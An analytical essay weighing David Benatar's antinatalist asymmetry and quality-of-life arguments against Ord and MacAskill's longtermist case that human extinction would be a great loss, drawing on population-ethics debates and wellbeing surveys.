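# David Benatar's Pessimism and the Longtermist Case for Humanity's Future

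## Benatar's case against existence and the longtermist case for survival

In *Better Never to Have Been* (2006), the South African philosopher David Benatar argued that coming into existence is always a serious harm, that having children is always wrong, and that it would be better if humanity stopped having children and died out. Toby Ord and William MacAskill, philosophers who helped start the effective altruism movement, take nearly the opposite view. In *The Precipice* (Ord, 2020) and *What We Owe the Future* (MacAskill, 2022), they count the loss of all future people among the worst things about extinction, in addition to the deaths of everyone alive at the time.

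Benatar defends a form of antinatalism, the view that it is wrong, or usually wrong, to bring new people (or any sentient beings) into existence. His version is about as strict as the view gets. In *Schopenhauer and anti-natalism*, Janaway (2025) reads him as holding that every human agent has a duty not to bring any possible child into existence. Ord and MacAskill defend longtermism, the view that one of the key moral priorities today is to make the distant future go better. Neither side denies that the interests of future people matter. In an interview with Farsight, *The Case for Anti-Natalism*, Benatar said that the way to safeguard those interests is to stop creating more people. He doubts that the future is worth having, but this pessimism implies nothing about how likely humanity is to die out soon.

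### The asymmetry between pain and pleasure

Benatar's best-known argument compares two scenarios, one in which a person X exists and one in which X never does. He uses pain and pleasure as examples of harms and benefits generally, so a reader who cares more about knowledge or friendship can substitute those for pleasure.

| | X exists | X never exists |
|---|---|---|
| **Pain** | (1) Present: bad | (3) Absent: good, even though nobody enjoys its absence |
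| **Pleasure** | (2) Present: good | (4) Absent: not bad, because its absence deprives nobody |

Almost everyone accepts the left-hand column. The right-hand column is more puzzling, because it is unclear how the absence of pain can be good when there is nobody for it to be good for. Benatar answers in *Better Never to Have Been* that we judge the absence from the side of the child the parents could have had. Nobody can tell which child that would have been, but any such child would have had an interest in avoiding the pain. He thinks a missing pleasure, however, is bad only when somebody misses out on it, and in the second scenario there is no such person.

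In *Every Conceivable Harm* (2012), a reply to critics, Benatar explained that "good" and "not bad" in the right-hand column are comparative. Absent pain and absent pleasure are both neutral in themselves. Absent pain is "good" in that it is better than the pain in cell 1, and absent pleasure is "not bad" in that it is no worse than the pleasure in cell 2. This matters because many people would agree that an uninhabited planet is nothing to mourn without agreeing that it is no worse than the same planet full of happy people.

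Why believe it, then? Benatar's main support is that the asymmetry explains four judgments which he takes most people to hold already:

- We have a duty not to create people who would lead miserable lives, but no duty to create people who would lead happy ones.
- It is odd to have a child for the sake of the benefit to that child, but not at all odd to refrain because the child would suffer.
- Parents can regret, for a child's own sake, having created a child who suffers. Nobody can regret a failure to create a happy child for the sake of the child who never existed.
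- We feel sad for people suffering in distant countries, but not for the happy people who might have lived on an empty island or on Mars.

If the absence of pleasure were bad even where it deprived nobody, we would have reason to grieve for the Martians who never existed, and a prospective parent could sensibly cite the child's future enjoyment as a reason to conceive. If the absence of pain were not good, the child's future suffering would give the same parent no reason not to conceive. The argument is therefore an inference to the best explanation. It depends on these judgments being sound and on there being no better explanation of them, and critics have disputed both. Benatar concedes that he cannot persuade anyone who takes the falsity of his conclusion as given.

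### From the table to extinction

Benatar compares the two scenarios row by row in the table. In the top row, never existing has an advantage because the absence of pain is better than its presence. In the bottom row, existing has no matching advantage because, although the pleasures are good for X, their absence would have been no worse. Since only never existing has an advantage, he concludes that it is preferable and that coming into existence is a harm.

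Benatar offers an analogy for anyone who finds the bottom row hard to accept. He imagines two people, Sick, who regularly falls ill but recovers quickly, and Healthy, who cannot recover quickly but never falls ill. The capacity for quick recovery is good for Sick, but it gives him no advantage over Healthy, who never needs it. Benatar thinks roughly the same is true of pleasure, which is good for people who exist but gives them no advantage over someone who never exists.

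The comparison does not depend on how much pleasure a life contains. Benatar accepts that a life of utter bliss spoiled only by one pinprick would still be worse than no life at all, though the harm would be tiny. The only exception is a life with nothing bad in it. Brown, a critic of the argument, points out that Benatar says we should be indifferent between living such a life and never existing. Benatar's claim that existing is always worse than never existing therefore depends on the fact that every actual life contains something bad.

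The pinprick case also shows that the asymmetry alone doesn't support the conclusion that people should stop having children. Benatar says the benefits to other people, such as the parents, would easily outweigh a harm that small. He needs the harm to be large, and he argues for that separately.

In his quality-of-life argument, Benatar claims that even the best human lives are very bad. He thinks people fail to see how bad their lives are because they recall the good more readily than the bad, adapt to misfortune, and overlook the troubles that everyone shares. He concludes that creating a child seriously harms that child, or at least exposes the child to a high risk of serious harm without consent.

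This second argument does not rely on the table. Someone who thinks that absent pleasure is a real loss could still hold that actual lives contain too much suffering to be worth starting. The table does not rely on lives being bad either, as the pinprick case shows, so refuting one argument does not refute the other. Benatar compares procreation to Russian roulette with the gun aimed at the child's head, where every chamber is loaded if the asymmetry holds and some are loaded even if it fails.

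Benatar's arguments are not equally useful to him. He grants that the asymmetry alone is insufficient for antinatalism, since it leaves the size of the harm open. David Wasserman, who co-wrote a book with him on the ethics of procreation, made the same point in the Prindle Institute's *Ethics in Focus with David Benatar and David Wasserman* and said "the real moral action" was in the claims about quality of life. Magnusson (2019) goes further, arguing that the asymmetry is both unsuccessful and unnecessary. That seems fair about the case against having children, but the asymmetry matters much more to whether extinction would be a loss, because it is the argument that would apply however good future lives became.

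If every new life seriously harms the person who lives it, the best number of new people is zero, and a species that creates no new people goes extinct. Benatar calculates that if each couple has three children, one original pair will have 88,572 descendants over ten generations. He sees each of them as an avoidable victim. He also holds that, other things being equal, extinction is better sooner than later, because a later end means more people are harmed.

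The qualification "other things being equal" matters here because the last people alive would probably suffer from having no younger generation behind them. A review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews stresses that, on Benatar's view, a rushed extinction would be very bad for millions of existing people. He therefore leaves room for a phased extinction, in which each of a few successive generations has fewer children than the one before. He wants humanity to end through people not reproducing and rejects killing as a means. The step also assumes that nothing else about a populated world, such as its art or knowledge, makes up for the harm to the people in it.

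### Lives worth starting and lives worth continuing

People new to this view often ask why its defenders go on living. Benatar replies that "a life worth living" can mean either a life worth starting or a life worth continuing. A life is worth starting if bringing that person into existence would be good, or at least harmless. A life is worth continuing if the person already living it would be better off going on. He thinks ending a life requires a much stronger justification than declining to start one, so a life that was not worth starting can still be well worth continuing.

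Benatar gives the example of a missing limb. Most people think that life without a limb is worth continuing, and most of the same people, he says, think it better not to create somebody who will lack one. The example is perhaps weaker than he supposes, since people who make the second judgment may be picturing a different, able-bodied child being born instead. But his underlying reason does not depend on the example. Somebody who exists has an interest in continuing to exist, usually a very strong one, which can outweigh a great deal of suffering. A merely possible person has no such interest that could outweigh the harms of life.

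The table also gives a different result for death. Absent pleasure is "not bad" only where its absence deprives nobody. On the ordinary view of death, dying at forty deprives a woman of the pleasures she would have had at fifty. Benatar can therefore say that both coming into existence and dying harm her.

Sullivan-Bissett, in *Better to Return Whence We Came*, restates her earlier argument that the asymmetry leads to pro-mortalism, the view that ceasing to exist is better than continuing. Leak (2026), in *Better Never to Have Been, Better to Cease to Be*, calls the question unresolved. Benatar answers that the inference needs an extra premise, the Epicurean claim that death deprives the dead of nothing, and that anyone who believed this would have no reason to find pro-mortalism alarming. He is right that his asymmetry alone does not imply that living people would be better off dead. His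 quality-of-life argument is a bigger problem for him, because the worse he says ordinary lives are, the stronger the interest in continuing them must be to make them worth continuing. He can reply that the worst harms often come late in life, and that people can overrate a life which is still worth continuing.

### The longtermist premises

Plant (2023), in *William MacAskill, What We Owe The Future*, a critical review, gives MacAskill's case as three premises: future people count, there could be lots of them, and we can make their lives go better. The case for survival needs slightly more than this. Preventing extinction does not improve the life of anyone who would have lived anyway; it lets people live who otherwise would not. And their existence is a gain only if their lives are good, a claim that MacAskill defends separately. With those additions the premises are:

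1. Future people count, including people who will exist only if we act so that they do.
2. There could be very many of them.
3. We can affect whether they exist and how they fare.
4. Their lives would be good on balance.

MacAskill supports the first premise with an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit. If a hiker drops a shard of glass and a child later steps on it, it should make no difference to the hiker whether that happens next week or a century from now. The second premise follows from how long humanity could last. For the third, MacAskill points to past changes he thinks people could have prevented or brought about, such as the abolition of slavery, and to present dangers such as engineered pathogens and great-power war. He bases the fourth on an optimistic view of where the world's wellbeing is heading, which Plant considers speculative.

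Plant objects that premises of this kind cannot show that anything is a "key priority", since we could equally say that philosophers matter, that there could be many of them, and that we can make their lives go better. This is a good objection to MacAskill's presentation, but the dispute with Benatar depends on a more modest conclusion, that extinction would be an enormous loss. The four premises come close to establishing that conclusion once we add a way of valuing populations.

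MacAskill prefers the total view, on which the value of an outcome is the sum of the wellbeing in it. If *N* people would live after some date, with average wellbeing *w*, then extinction on that date loses *N* × *w*. But because he is uncertain between moral theories, he adopts a critical level view, on which a life improves the world only if its wellbeing exceeds some positive level *c*. The loss is then *N* × (*w* − *c*). If *c* is 2, a life with wellbeing 10 adds 8 to the value of the world, and a life with wellbeing 1 subtracts 1. MacAskill sets the level low, so the two views give nearly the same result, but a higher level would weaken his case.

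Longtermists usually speak of existential risk, which is broader than the risk of extinction. Ord defines it as a risk that threatens the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Extinction would destroy that potential, but so would a permanent collapse of civilisation or a permanent dystopia, even though people would still be alive. A disaster that killed billions but left the survivors able to rebuild would not count. Ord's use of "potential" relies on premise 4, since extinction destroys something of value only if the future would have been worth having. Benatar can agree with Ord that a permanent dystopia would be terrible and still deny that extinction should be classed with it.

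Benatar uses the asymmetry to attack premise 1. He rejects its clause about people whose existence depends on us, at least where their happiness is meant to be a reason for creating them. He does not deny that people who will exist anyway count, and he tells those who have children against his advice to look after them. Plant, who does not argue for antinatalism, questions the same clause. MacAskill's hiker example shows that distance in time is irrelevant, Plant argues, but almost all the people of the far future are hypothetical, and it is much less clear that hypothetical people count. Some philosophers conclude that adding a person with a good life is in itself neither good nor bad, a position known as the intuition of neutrality. Benatar's claim is stronger, because he counts the pains of possible people fully as reasons against creating them but does not count their pleasures as reasons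 in favour.

Benatar uses the quality-of-life argument against premise 4. He can dispute the sign of *w* without challenging the total view. If the average future life would be bad, the sum that MacAskill hopes to protect is negative, and every additional person makes it worse.

Benatar does not dispute premise 2, and he needs at least part of premise 3, since he wants people to decide against creating the next generation. Longtermists want to prevent extinction because the future population could be huge, but for Benatar, a larger future population means that extinction would avert more harm.

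## Whether Benatar's asymmetry makes extinction the better outcome

Benatar's asymmetry applies within a single life, whose pains count against starting it but whose pleasures do not count in favour. Many philosophers reject that claim but accept the procreation asymmetry, which concerns whole lives. On this view, adding a miserable life makes the world worse, but adding a happy life does not make it better. Creating a joyful life that includes one toothache is therefore neutral under the procreation asymmetry, because the life is still happy, but a small harm under Benatar's.

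The two asymmetries are easy to confuse because Benatar cites common judgments about creating miserable and happy people as evidence for his own. But someone can share those judgments without accepting his explanation of them, so each asymmetry needs to be assessed separately.

### Holtug's argument and the decomposition principle

The philosopher Nils Holtug argued in 2004 that the procreation asymmetry favours extinction. He imagines that the last few inhabitants of Earth would be equally happy whether they had children and carried on the human race or had none. If they have children, billions of people will eventually live, and a few of them are bound to be miserable. Under the asymmetry, the misery of those few counts against creating them, but "the happiness of the rest would count for nothing". If 1% of ten billion future people had miserable lives, we would count 100 million bad lives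 and ignore 9.9 billion good ones. Holtug therefore reaches Benatar's conclusion about extinction without needing to claim that a pinprick can make a life not worth starting.

In *Do not go gentle*, Mogensen (2021) argues that this inference fails. It relies on what the philosopher Johann Frick calls the decomposition principle, that a bad change combined with a neutral change must be bad overall. If "neutral" meant "worth exactly zero", the principle would follow from arithmetic, since a negative number plus zero is negative. But the philosopher John Broome has shown that "neutral" should not be understood that way.

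Broome argues against the intuition of neutrality, the half of the procreation asymmetry that deals with happy lives. Suppose Afryea exists with a lifetime welfare of 5, where anything above zero is a life worth living, and we could add Beom-seok at either 5 or 6. If adding a happy person leaves the world exactly as good as before, both larger populations are as good as Afryea alone, and so as good as each other, even though the one with Beom-seok at 6 is better for him and worse for nobody.

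Defenders of neutrality can avoid this by saying that the larger and smaller populations are incomparable, meaning that neither is better and they are not equally good. Careers can seem incomparable in the same way. Someone might think a career in law is neither better nor worse than one in music, and still think so after the law firm raises its offer by £100. If the two careers had been exactly equal, the extra £100 would have made law the better one.

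Incomparability has a surprising consequence, though, which Broome drew out with a case like this one:

| Outcome | Afryea | Beom-seok |
|---|---|---|
| Afryea alone | 5 | never exists |
| Unequal pair | 5 | 1 |
| Equal pair | 4 | 4 |

The equal pair is better than the unequal pair, since the same people exist with more total welfare and no inequality. By neutrality, the unequal pair is not worse than Afryea alone. So the equal pair is not worse than Afryea alone either, because if it were, the unequal pair would be worse still. Yet moving from Afryea alone to the equal pair only makes Afryea worse off, which is bad, and adds a happy person, which is supposedly neutral. The neutral change has cancelled the bad one. Broome calls this kind of neutrality "greedy" and takes it as a reason to reject neutrality. Many of his respondents reject the decomposition principle instead. One of them is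 Nebel, who defends the claim in *Asymmetries in the Value of Existence* that existing can be worse than not existing for a miserable person without being better than not existing for a happy one.

Tomi Francis adapted the case to bear directly on Holtug. It again starts with Afryea alone at 5, and adding two people at 1 each is neutral. Mogensen thinks it is plausibly an improvement if one of the newcomers has −1 instead and the other has 5, since one gains more than the other loses. If so, Afryea alone is not better than a world with Afryea, one miserable newcomer and one happy one, and a future that contains some miserable people is not automatically worse than no future.

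The argument assumes that a gain to one newcomer can make up for another's misery, at least when we compare populations made up of the same people. Someone who thinks that no amount of happiness for others can compensate for a miserable life will reject this assumption and can still agree with Holtug. But that is a further view about trade-offs between people, which the procreation asymmetry does not imply.

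### Mogensen's reply to Benatar

Mogensen finds that Benatar makes the same unstated assumption, that something bad and something neutral must add up to something bad. Benatar reasons that existing has a disadvantage, the pain, and no matching advantage, so existing is worse overall.

To show that Benatar cannot rely on this assumption, Mogensen compares three possibilities for one person, Davina, whose life would have two periods:

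| Possibility | First period | Second period |
|---|---|---|
| Never existing | – | – |
| Mild life | 1 | 1 |
| Mixed life | 5 | −1 |

The mild life contains no suffering, so it falls under Benatar's one exception, and he thinks we should be indifferent between it and never existing. But the mixed life seems better for Davina than the mild one, since its suffering is slight and its extra happiness is large. If never existing were better than the mixed life, it would also be better than the mild life, which Benatar denies. So the mixed life cannot be worse than never existing, even though it contains suffering.

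If "indifferent" meant that the mild life and never existing are exactly equal in value, things would be worse for Benatar. The mixed life is better than the mild life, so it would also be better than never existing. Broome's first problem would arise too, since a life of 2 and 2 is also painless and would have to be exactly as good as a life of 1 and 1. Benatar does better to say that painless lives and never existing are incomparable, but this is the kind of neutrality that can cancel bad things.

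Benatar could deny that the mixed life is better than the mild one, but this is hard to defend. People accept painful operations for the sake of the years afterwards, and Benatar himself thinks that pleasures matter a great deal to those who already exist. Giving extra weight to pain doesn't help either. If each unit of pain counted five times over, the mixed life would come to 0 and the mild life to 2, but raising the happy period from 5 to 10 would put the mixed life ahead again. Benatar would need to hold that no amount of happiness can make up for any suffering, however slight. Some people believe this about torture, but his claim that existence is always a harm requires it to be true of pinpricks as well.

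A more promising reply is that the ranking of outcomes depends on which options are available. Frick gave this reply about Afryea and Beom-seok in 2022, and Mogensen (2023) responds to it in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*. On Frick's view, the unequal pair is not worse than Afryea alone when those are the only two options. Once the equal pair is also available, choosing the unequal pair is unjust to Beom-seok, who could have had 4 rather than 1, and this injustice makes the unequal pair worse than Afryea alone. This breaks the chain of comparisons, so Frick can still say that the equal pair is worse than Afryea alone.

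Benatar could say something similar about Davina. If her parents could have given her the mixed life, she might have a complaint about getting only the mild one, so the mild life would stop being neutral. He could then consistently rank never existing first, the mixed life second and the mild life last.

Mogensen objects to Frick that outcomes can come about without anybody choosing them. It would be odd if the equal pair were no worse than Afryea alone when the outcome arose naturally, but worse when we chose it. This objection seems to damage Benatar's claim about extinction more than his advice to prospective parents, who do face a choice. He thinks a world without people would be better, presumably even if it came about through universal infertility that nobody chose.

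Benatar's account of what he is comparing makes the reply even harder to defend. Smyth points out in *Nothing Personal* that Benatar treats "better for a person never to exist" as shorthand for a ranking of possible worlds, based on the interests of the person who exists in one of them. If he is ranking worlds, it is natural to rank all three of Davina's possibilities together, and then Mogensen's argument works.

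Mogensen does not dispute the four cells in Benatar's table, so Benatar can keep his asymmetry and give up only the conclusion he draws from it. The argument also doesn't show that existing is a benefit, since "not worse than never existing" is weaker than "better". But without the decomposition principle, Benatar can't infer that extinction would be better no matter how good future lives became, and he has to argue that the lives in question are bad.

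### Neutrality can cancel good things too

Longtermists might try to use the same reasoning to argue that, even if adding happy people is neutral, humanity's survival is good for other reasons, such as its art and science or the comfort living people take in having successors. If nearly all future lives are worth living, those goods would seem to make survival better than extinction.

Mogensen shows why they may not. Suppose that in the first outcome Afryea exists alone and has 5, as before. In the second, she has 6 and Beom-seok exists at 1. In the third, both have 5. The third is better than the second because its total is higher and everyone is equally well off. By neutrality, the third is not better than the first. So the second cannot be better than the first either, which means that adding Beom-seok has cancelled the improvement from Afryea's gain, even though his life is worth living.

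For human survival, this means that a benefit to the last generation might not make it better for humanity to continue, because the arrival of future generations could cancel that benefit. Mogensen says only that this could happen. That caution seems right, because the case depends on a same-sized population that is better overall but gives Afryea no gain. Even the possibility is awkward for anyone who found neutrality attractive because it seemed to let us ignore changes in population size. Broome himself objects that if additional lives can cancel other goods and bads, we can hardly ever ignore them.

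Mogensen has since published an abridged version of this work as a chapter, *Would a World Without Us Be Worse?*, in *Essays on Longtermism* (2025), edited by Hilary Greaves, Jacob Barrett and David Thorstad.

### MacAskill's case against neutrality

MacAskill avoids these difficulties by rejecting neutrality. In chapter 8 of *What We Owe the Future*, he argues that whatever convinces us that it is bad to create a life of suffering should also convince us that it is good to create a flourishing one. He also asks readers to imagine some happy children going on to live rewarding lives. He thinks the world seems at least a little better because they exist, even apart from their effects on others.

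Neither consideration is as strong as MacAskill suggests. Benatar's asymmetry, if sound, supports the first claim but not the second. Some theories of wellbeing also treat happiness as just freedom from cravings and frustration. On those theories, a miserable life is bad, but a perfectly contented one is no better than an empty world. The example of the children is ambiguous because we are imagining children who already exist, and even Benatar thinks it matters how their lives continue.

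McMahan (2024), in *Thou Shalt Not Create; But If Thou Dost, Thou Shalt Kill?*, gives a better argument for a similar conclusion. A woman has a condition that would leave any child she conceives now with almost no sense of smell. If she first takes medication for six weeks, she will conceive a different child, who can enjoy food normally. Most people think she ought to wait. But the only predictable difference is that the second child's life would contain more good, so the goods in a merely possible life do seem to give us reasons. McMahan also asks why, if goods can make up for evils within one life, they should never do so when we evaluate the world impersonally. He concludes that we have some reason to create well-off people, but a stronger reason not to create people who are equally badly off.

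Defenders of neutrality can reply that the smell case shows only that, if we are going to create somebody, we should create the person who will be better off. It does not show that we have any reason to create somebody rather than nobody. This reply must make our reasons depend on what else we are going to do, but it is not obviously mistaken. It is close to Frick's strategy.

MacAskill also appeals to ordinary opinion, citing a survey by Lucius Caviola and colleagues in which people were as positive about creating a new happy person as they were negative about creating a new unhappy one. Other results from the same research look less symmetrical. On average, participants thought a population needed at least three happy people for every unhappy one for its existence to be better than its non-existence. In a pilot study where 172 people were asked about pushing a button to create a new world,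 the median ratio was 100 to 1.

These answers don't support neutrality either. If happy lives counted for nothing, no ratio would be high enough, so even the people who answered 100 to 1 gave happy lives some weight. The answers fit McMahan's weaker asymmetry better. One of the researchers has also warned against reading much into a single study of this kind, because changes in wording that should have made no difference sometimes changed the answers a lot.

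Plant complains that MacAskill neither motivates nor defends neutrality before dismissing it, though several philosophers have concluded after serious reflection that it is roughly correct. He also notes that MacAskill defends the total view in about four pages. MacAskill does give reasons, so the complaint is best read as being about how little he says in favor of neutrality. The omission matters because, as Plant says, neutrality would make us indifferent to whether happy future generations exist.

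MacAskill rejects neutrality, but he must still choose between the total view and a critical level view. Both give each new life a definite value, so no addition can be greedy. On the total view, Afryea alone is worth 5, the unequal pair 6 and the equal pair 8. With a critical level of 2, the same outcomes are worth 3, 2 and 4, so adding Beom-seok at 1 now makes the world worse, and no paradox remains.

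A positive critical level also helps avoid what Parfit called the repugnant conclusion. On the total view, for any population with excellent lives, some much larger population with lives barely worth living would be better. A critical level blocks this by giving such lives a negative value, even though they are worth living. Mogensen adds that a level high enough to avoid the repugnant conclusion would probably put most wild animals below it too, so that the world would be better without them. A positive level also reproduces a weak form of the procreation asymmetry, since a bad life lowers the value of the world by more than an equally good life raises it. With the level at 2, adding one person at 5 and another at −5 changes the value of the world by 3 − 7 = −4.

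MacAskill keeps his critical level low, which limits these problems but leaves him close to the total view and its repugnant conclusion. Plant notes that many philosophers still regard that conclusion as disqualifying, although MacAskill and 28 others signed a statement that it is not a decisive objection. MacAskill bases the low level on work by Ord and Greaves about how to proceed when uncertain between theories of population ethics. The theories he mentions include some meant to capture neutrality, but apparently none on which bad lives count for more than good ones. Giving substantial weight to theories that count bad lives for more might well change the result.

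### Counting losses only for people who exist

In *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition?*, Roberts (2025) defends a middle position, on which extinction is neither better nor worse for the sake of the people who would have lived. Roberts is replying to a different paper by McMahan, who regards human extinction as the worst of all practically possible outcomes.

McMahan bases his explanation on a case from the philosopher Jonathan Glover, in which everyone alive can take a pill that makes them better off but infertile. In the version Roberts sets out, the pill raises existing people's welfare from 8 to 10 and prevents a great many future lives at 10. McMahan judges that taking it would make things worse. He argues that, since the pill benefits everyone alive, it must be bad because of something about the people who will never exist.

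Roberts agrees that merely possible people matter for their own sakes, and even that existing with a good life is better for a person than never existing. But she thinks a loss counts against an outcome only if the person who suffers it exists at some time in that outcome. A miserable child's suffering therefore counts, because the child exists in the outcome where things go badly for them, while the happiness missed by a child who is never conceived does not. Unlike Benatar, Roberts applies this test to how a person fares overall, so she does not conclude that one pinprick makes an otherwise happy life a harm.

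Roberts holds that extinction and survival are equally good if everyone in the future would be happy and nobody else would be affected. To deal with Broome's first problem, she restricts this to cases where no other available outcome is even better for the additional people. If Beom-seok could have had 6, adding him at 5 is worse than not adding him. This restriction allows her to treat neutrality as exact equality, but it also makes her ranking depend on which other outcomes are available, so Mogensen's objection to Frick seems to apply to her as well.

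Roberts's view changes once some future people would be miserable. McMahan imagines that we could populate a distant planet with many people at a wellbeing level of +10 and far fewer at −10. He argues that the procreation asymmetry would require us to leave the planet empty, which he finds unacceptable. Roberts replies that populating it is permissible because each possible person has a much better chance of a good life than of a bad one. She compares this to taking a risky gamble on behalf of your own child when the odds are very good.

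But Roberts ranks the populated planet below the empty one, because the populated planet contains miserable people and nothing about the empty one counts as a loss. Any realistic human future would include some miserable lives. On her view, then, extinction would be the better outcome, other things being equal, as Holtug argued, although we would be permitted to prevent it.

McMahan's weaker asymmetry avoids this result, but he acknowledges a dilemma. If the reason to create a well-off person is weak, the reason to prevent extinction is also weaker than many believe. If the reason to create such a person is strong, people have a duty to have children far more often than most of us would accept. The first half of the dilemma may be less serious for longtermists than it looks, because weak reasons can add up. Suppose that missing out on a happy life by never being born counts for a hundredth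 as much as an equal loss to an existing person. A couple deciding whether to have one child would then have only a small reason to do so, but a trillion such losses would count for as much as ten billion losses to existing people.

Roberts objects that people who hold views like this tend not to say what the ratio is, and she doubts that any ratio would be acceptable. She argues that if you are holding a kitten that needs rescuing, you cannot make up for abandoning it by creating twenty or even forty happy kittens. That seems right about the kitten, but the example has less force against efforts to prevent extinction that don't require abandoning anybody.

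## Whether lives are good enough, now and in the future

Someone could agree with MacAskill that it is good to create happy people and still not regret extinction, because they think most lives are bad. MacAskill discusses this view in chapter 9 of *What We Owe the Future*, citing Schopenhauer and Benatar as pessimists and Parfit as an optimist. But the philosopher Roger Crisp notes in *Pessimism about the Future* that Parfit was only weakly inclined to think the past had been worth it, and that Parfit said this might be wishful thinking. Parfit had more hope for the future, since sentient life may last for billions of years and our descendants may learn to eliminate suffering.

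### How many people have bad lives today

MacAskill told the 80,000 Hours podcast, run by a careers organisation he co-founded, that when he wrote the book nobody had published a study of how many people have lives with positive wellbeing. He therefore combines several imperfect sources.

In one global survey, people imagine a ladder numbered from 0, the worst possible life for them, to 10, the best, and say which step they are on. According to the *End Notes* to *What We Owe the Future*, about 5% of the world's population answer 0 or 1, and another 5% answer 2. MacAskill uses a British study of 70 people to decide which step is neutral, meaning that lives below it are bad. The blog Astral Codex Ten gives the result as 5–10% of people living below neutral, which would be roughly 400 to 800 million.

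The neutral point is the least reliable part of this evidence. Some of the 70 participants misunderstood the question. About half gave answers implying that every step on the ladder is above neutral, while a significant minority treated the bottom step as infinitely bad. An average of such answers is hard to interpret, and MacAskill himself says we need more research before drawing firm conclusions.

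Matthew Killingsworth and colleagues used a different method. They contacted people at random times and asked whether they would skip to the end of what they were doing if the outcome would be the same and there were no negative consequences. Someone making tea, for example, would immediately find themselves drinking it. On average, people chose to skip 40% of their waking hours, which critter.blog's *40% of the average life isn’t worth living* (2022) puts at almost six and a half hours a day.

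People might skip an experience they enjoy, such as a pleasant car journey to a theme park, because they are impatient for what comes next. MacAskill gives two reasons to think that impatience doesn't explain the result. In a smaller study, people looking back over their day skipped a similar share of it, even though they had nothing left to be impatient for. Happier people also skipped less, whereas if impatience were the explanation, happy and unhappy people should skip about equally often.

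A bigger limitation is that skipping shows whether an experience is worth having but not how good or bad it is. If the 60% of hours that people keep are worth +1 each and the 40% that they skip are worth −2 each, the day is slightly bad overall. Astral Codex Ten says that, after comparing the answers in various ways, the researchers found about 12% of people would skip their whole lives. The study was unpublished when MacAskill described it, so his readers could not check how the researchers used answers about hours to draw conclusions about whole lives.

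In a commissioned survey, Abigail Hoskin, Lucius Caviola and Joshua Lewis asked people in the US and India whether their lives contained more happiness or more suffering. MacAskill says that about 40% of the American respondents chose happiness and 16% chose suffering. The other 44%, a figure Astral Codex Ten gives, thought the two were about even. Astral Codex Ten describes the Indian results as similar, but MacAskill reports that only 9% of Indian respondents said they had more suffering, so they rated their lives noticeably better than the Americans did. He warns that neither sample necessarily represents its country.

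These answers are more awkward for MacAskill than the 16% alone would be. If wellbeing consists only of happiness and suffering, the people who said "even" have lives worth about zero, and on his critical level view such lives make the world worse. Adding them to the 16% would put 60% of the American respondents below the critical level. MacAskill could reply that other things also make a life go well, or that the happiest 40% are far enough above the critical level to make up for the rest, but the survey doesn't measure either.

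### Are people wrong about their own lives?

All of these methods rely on people judging their own experiences, so they are subject to the biases that Benatar finds in memory, adaptation and comparison with others. He told Farsight that most people say their quality of life is above average, which he called impossible (correctly, if "average" means the median). His other example was that people who lose the use of their legs rate their wellbeing lower at first, but their ratings later rise back towards the old level even though they still can't walk.

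This is good evidence that the reports are unreliable, but much weaker evidence that lives are bad. If a woman puts herself on step 7 of the ladder and optimism has added two steps, her true position is 5, still well above where MacAskill puts the neutral point. Benatar needs the error to be large enough that most people are actually below neutral, and none of his examples establishes how large it is.

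The biases also differ in which judgments they may make unreliable. If someone who can no longer walk feels almost as good as before, her later rating may be accurate. It is mistaken only if her wellbeing depends on something besides how she feels. MacAskill acknowledges that comparison with others is a serious problem for the ladder, but it is less obviously a problem when people decide whether to skip the next hour. Rosy memories shouldn't affect that decision either. People looking back gave a similar result, which suggests that memory doesn't distort much over a single day, though it may distort much more over a lifetime.

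The philosopher Jason Marsh draws a more cautious conclusion from the same kind of research. He thinks there is a real possibility that we can't trust people's assessments of their quality of life, and he finds this more plausible than Benatar's view that life is bad. Marsh's conclusion seems about right given the evidence, but it is still a problem for MacAskill, who would lose most of his evidence that people's lives are good today if we can't trust the reports.

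Benatar has other arguments that don't depend on bias. He says there is chronic pain but no chronic pleasure, and that most people would refuse an hour of the worst pain imaginable even in exchange for 23 hours of the most sublime pleasure. Both claims are plausible, but they are weak evidence about ordinary lives because most days contain neither extreme. When the interviewer suggested that knowledge might make life worthwhile, Benatar replied that we must then ask where we fall between knowing nothing and being omniscient. Everyone does badly by that standard, but this shows only that our lives could be better, and Benatar needs to show that they are worse than no life at all.

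### Later approval and the contented slave

Perhaps it doesn't matter whether people are right about how well their lives go, as long as they are glad to be alive. *Pessimism and Procreation*, a paper in *Philosophy and Phenomenological Research*, defends a version of this idea. It assumes for the sake of argument that existence makes people worse off, but still holds that having children would often be permissible.

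In the main example, a child could wake their father, who is ill and needs his sleep, to watch a meteor shower. This would make him worse off overall, but the child has excellent reason to believe he would be glad of it afterwards. Waking him seems permissible, because his future approval weakens the reason not to harm him. Parents can likewise often expect their children to approve of having been born, and to care about it far more than anyone cares about a meteor shower.

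Defenders of this reply can answer Benatar's point about bias. A mother may be biased towards her daughter, which is a reason to distrust her belief that her daughter's routine was the best in a gymnastics competition, but not to object to her delight in it. Similarly, if you learned that you were nearly sent home from the hospital with another family as a newborn, and would have had a better life with them, you might still be glad that you grew up with your own. You care about the particular people and projects in your actual life, and there seems to be nothing wrong with that.

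Benatar asks us to imagine somebody who genetically engineers a slave to be happy as a slave despite suffering great hardship. It would surely be unacceptable to keep breeding such people, so people's approval of their own lives can't always be enough to justify creating them. *Pessimism and Procreation* allows for exceptions, since approval may count for little if it rests on ignorance, if it is inappropriate, or if the suffering is too severe. But we then need to know why the slave's approval is inappropriate and ours isn't, given that evolution may have disposed us to approve of our lives much as the engineer disposed the slave.

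We would object to breeding contented slaves even if they hardly suffered, because nobody should own another person. Our reaction to the example is therefore a poor guide to how much suffering a person's approval of their own life can excuse. The paper also suggests that approval becomes inappropriate when a life is massively worse than non-existence, which might be true of the slave but not of most people. Benatar would dispute the claim about most people, so the argument again depends on how bad ordinary lives are.

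In any case, the approval argument doesn't help longtermists much. It might make having children permissible, but it doesn't make the children's lives any better for them, so it adds nothing to MacAskill's total.

### Farmed and wild animals

Animals change that total a great deal. By MacAskill's very rough estimate, fish account for about 80% of all the years of vertebrate life so far, amphibians and reptiles for about 20%, and humans for less than a thousandth of one percent. Whether life so far has been good therefore depends mainly on what it is like to be a fish, which he guesses is about neutral. He thinks animals in factory farms clearly have bad lives, and he accepts that most wild animals probably fall below even a low critical level. When pressed on whether life to date has been good overall, he first called it unclear, then said it probably had been.

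MacAskill expects animals to matter less to total wellbeing in future. He thinks most future beings will be agents who can plan and improve their circumstances, as humans have done since the Industrial Revolution, and that few will be at the mercy of others as farmed animals are. He may be right, but it isn't encouraging that people built factory farms while their own lives were getting better.

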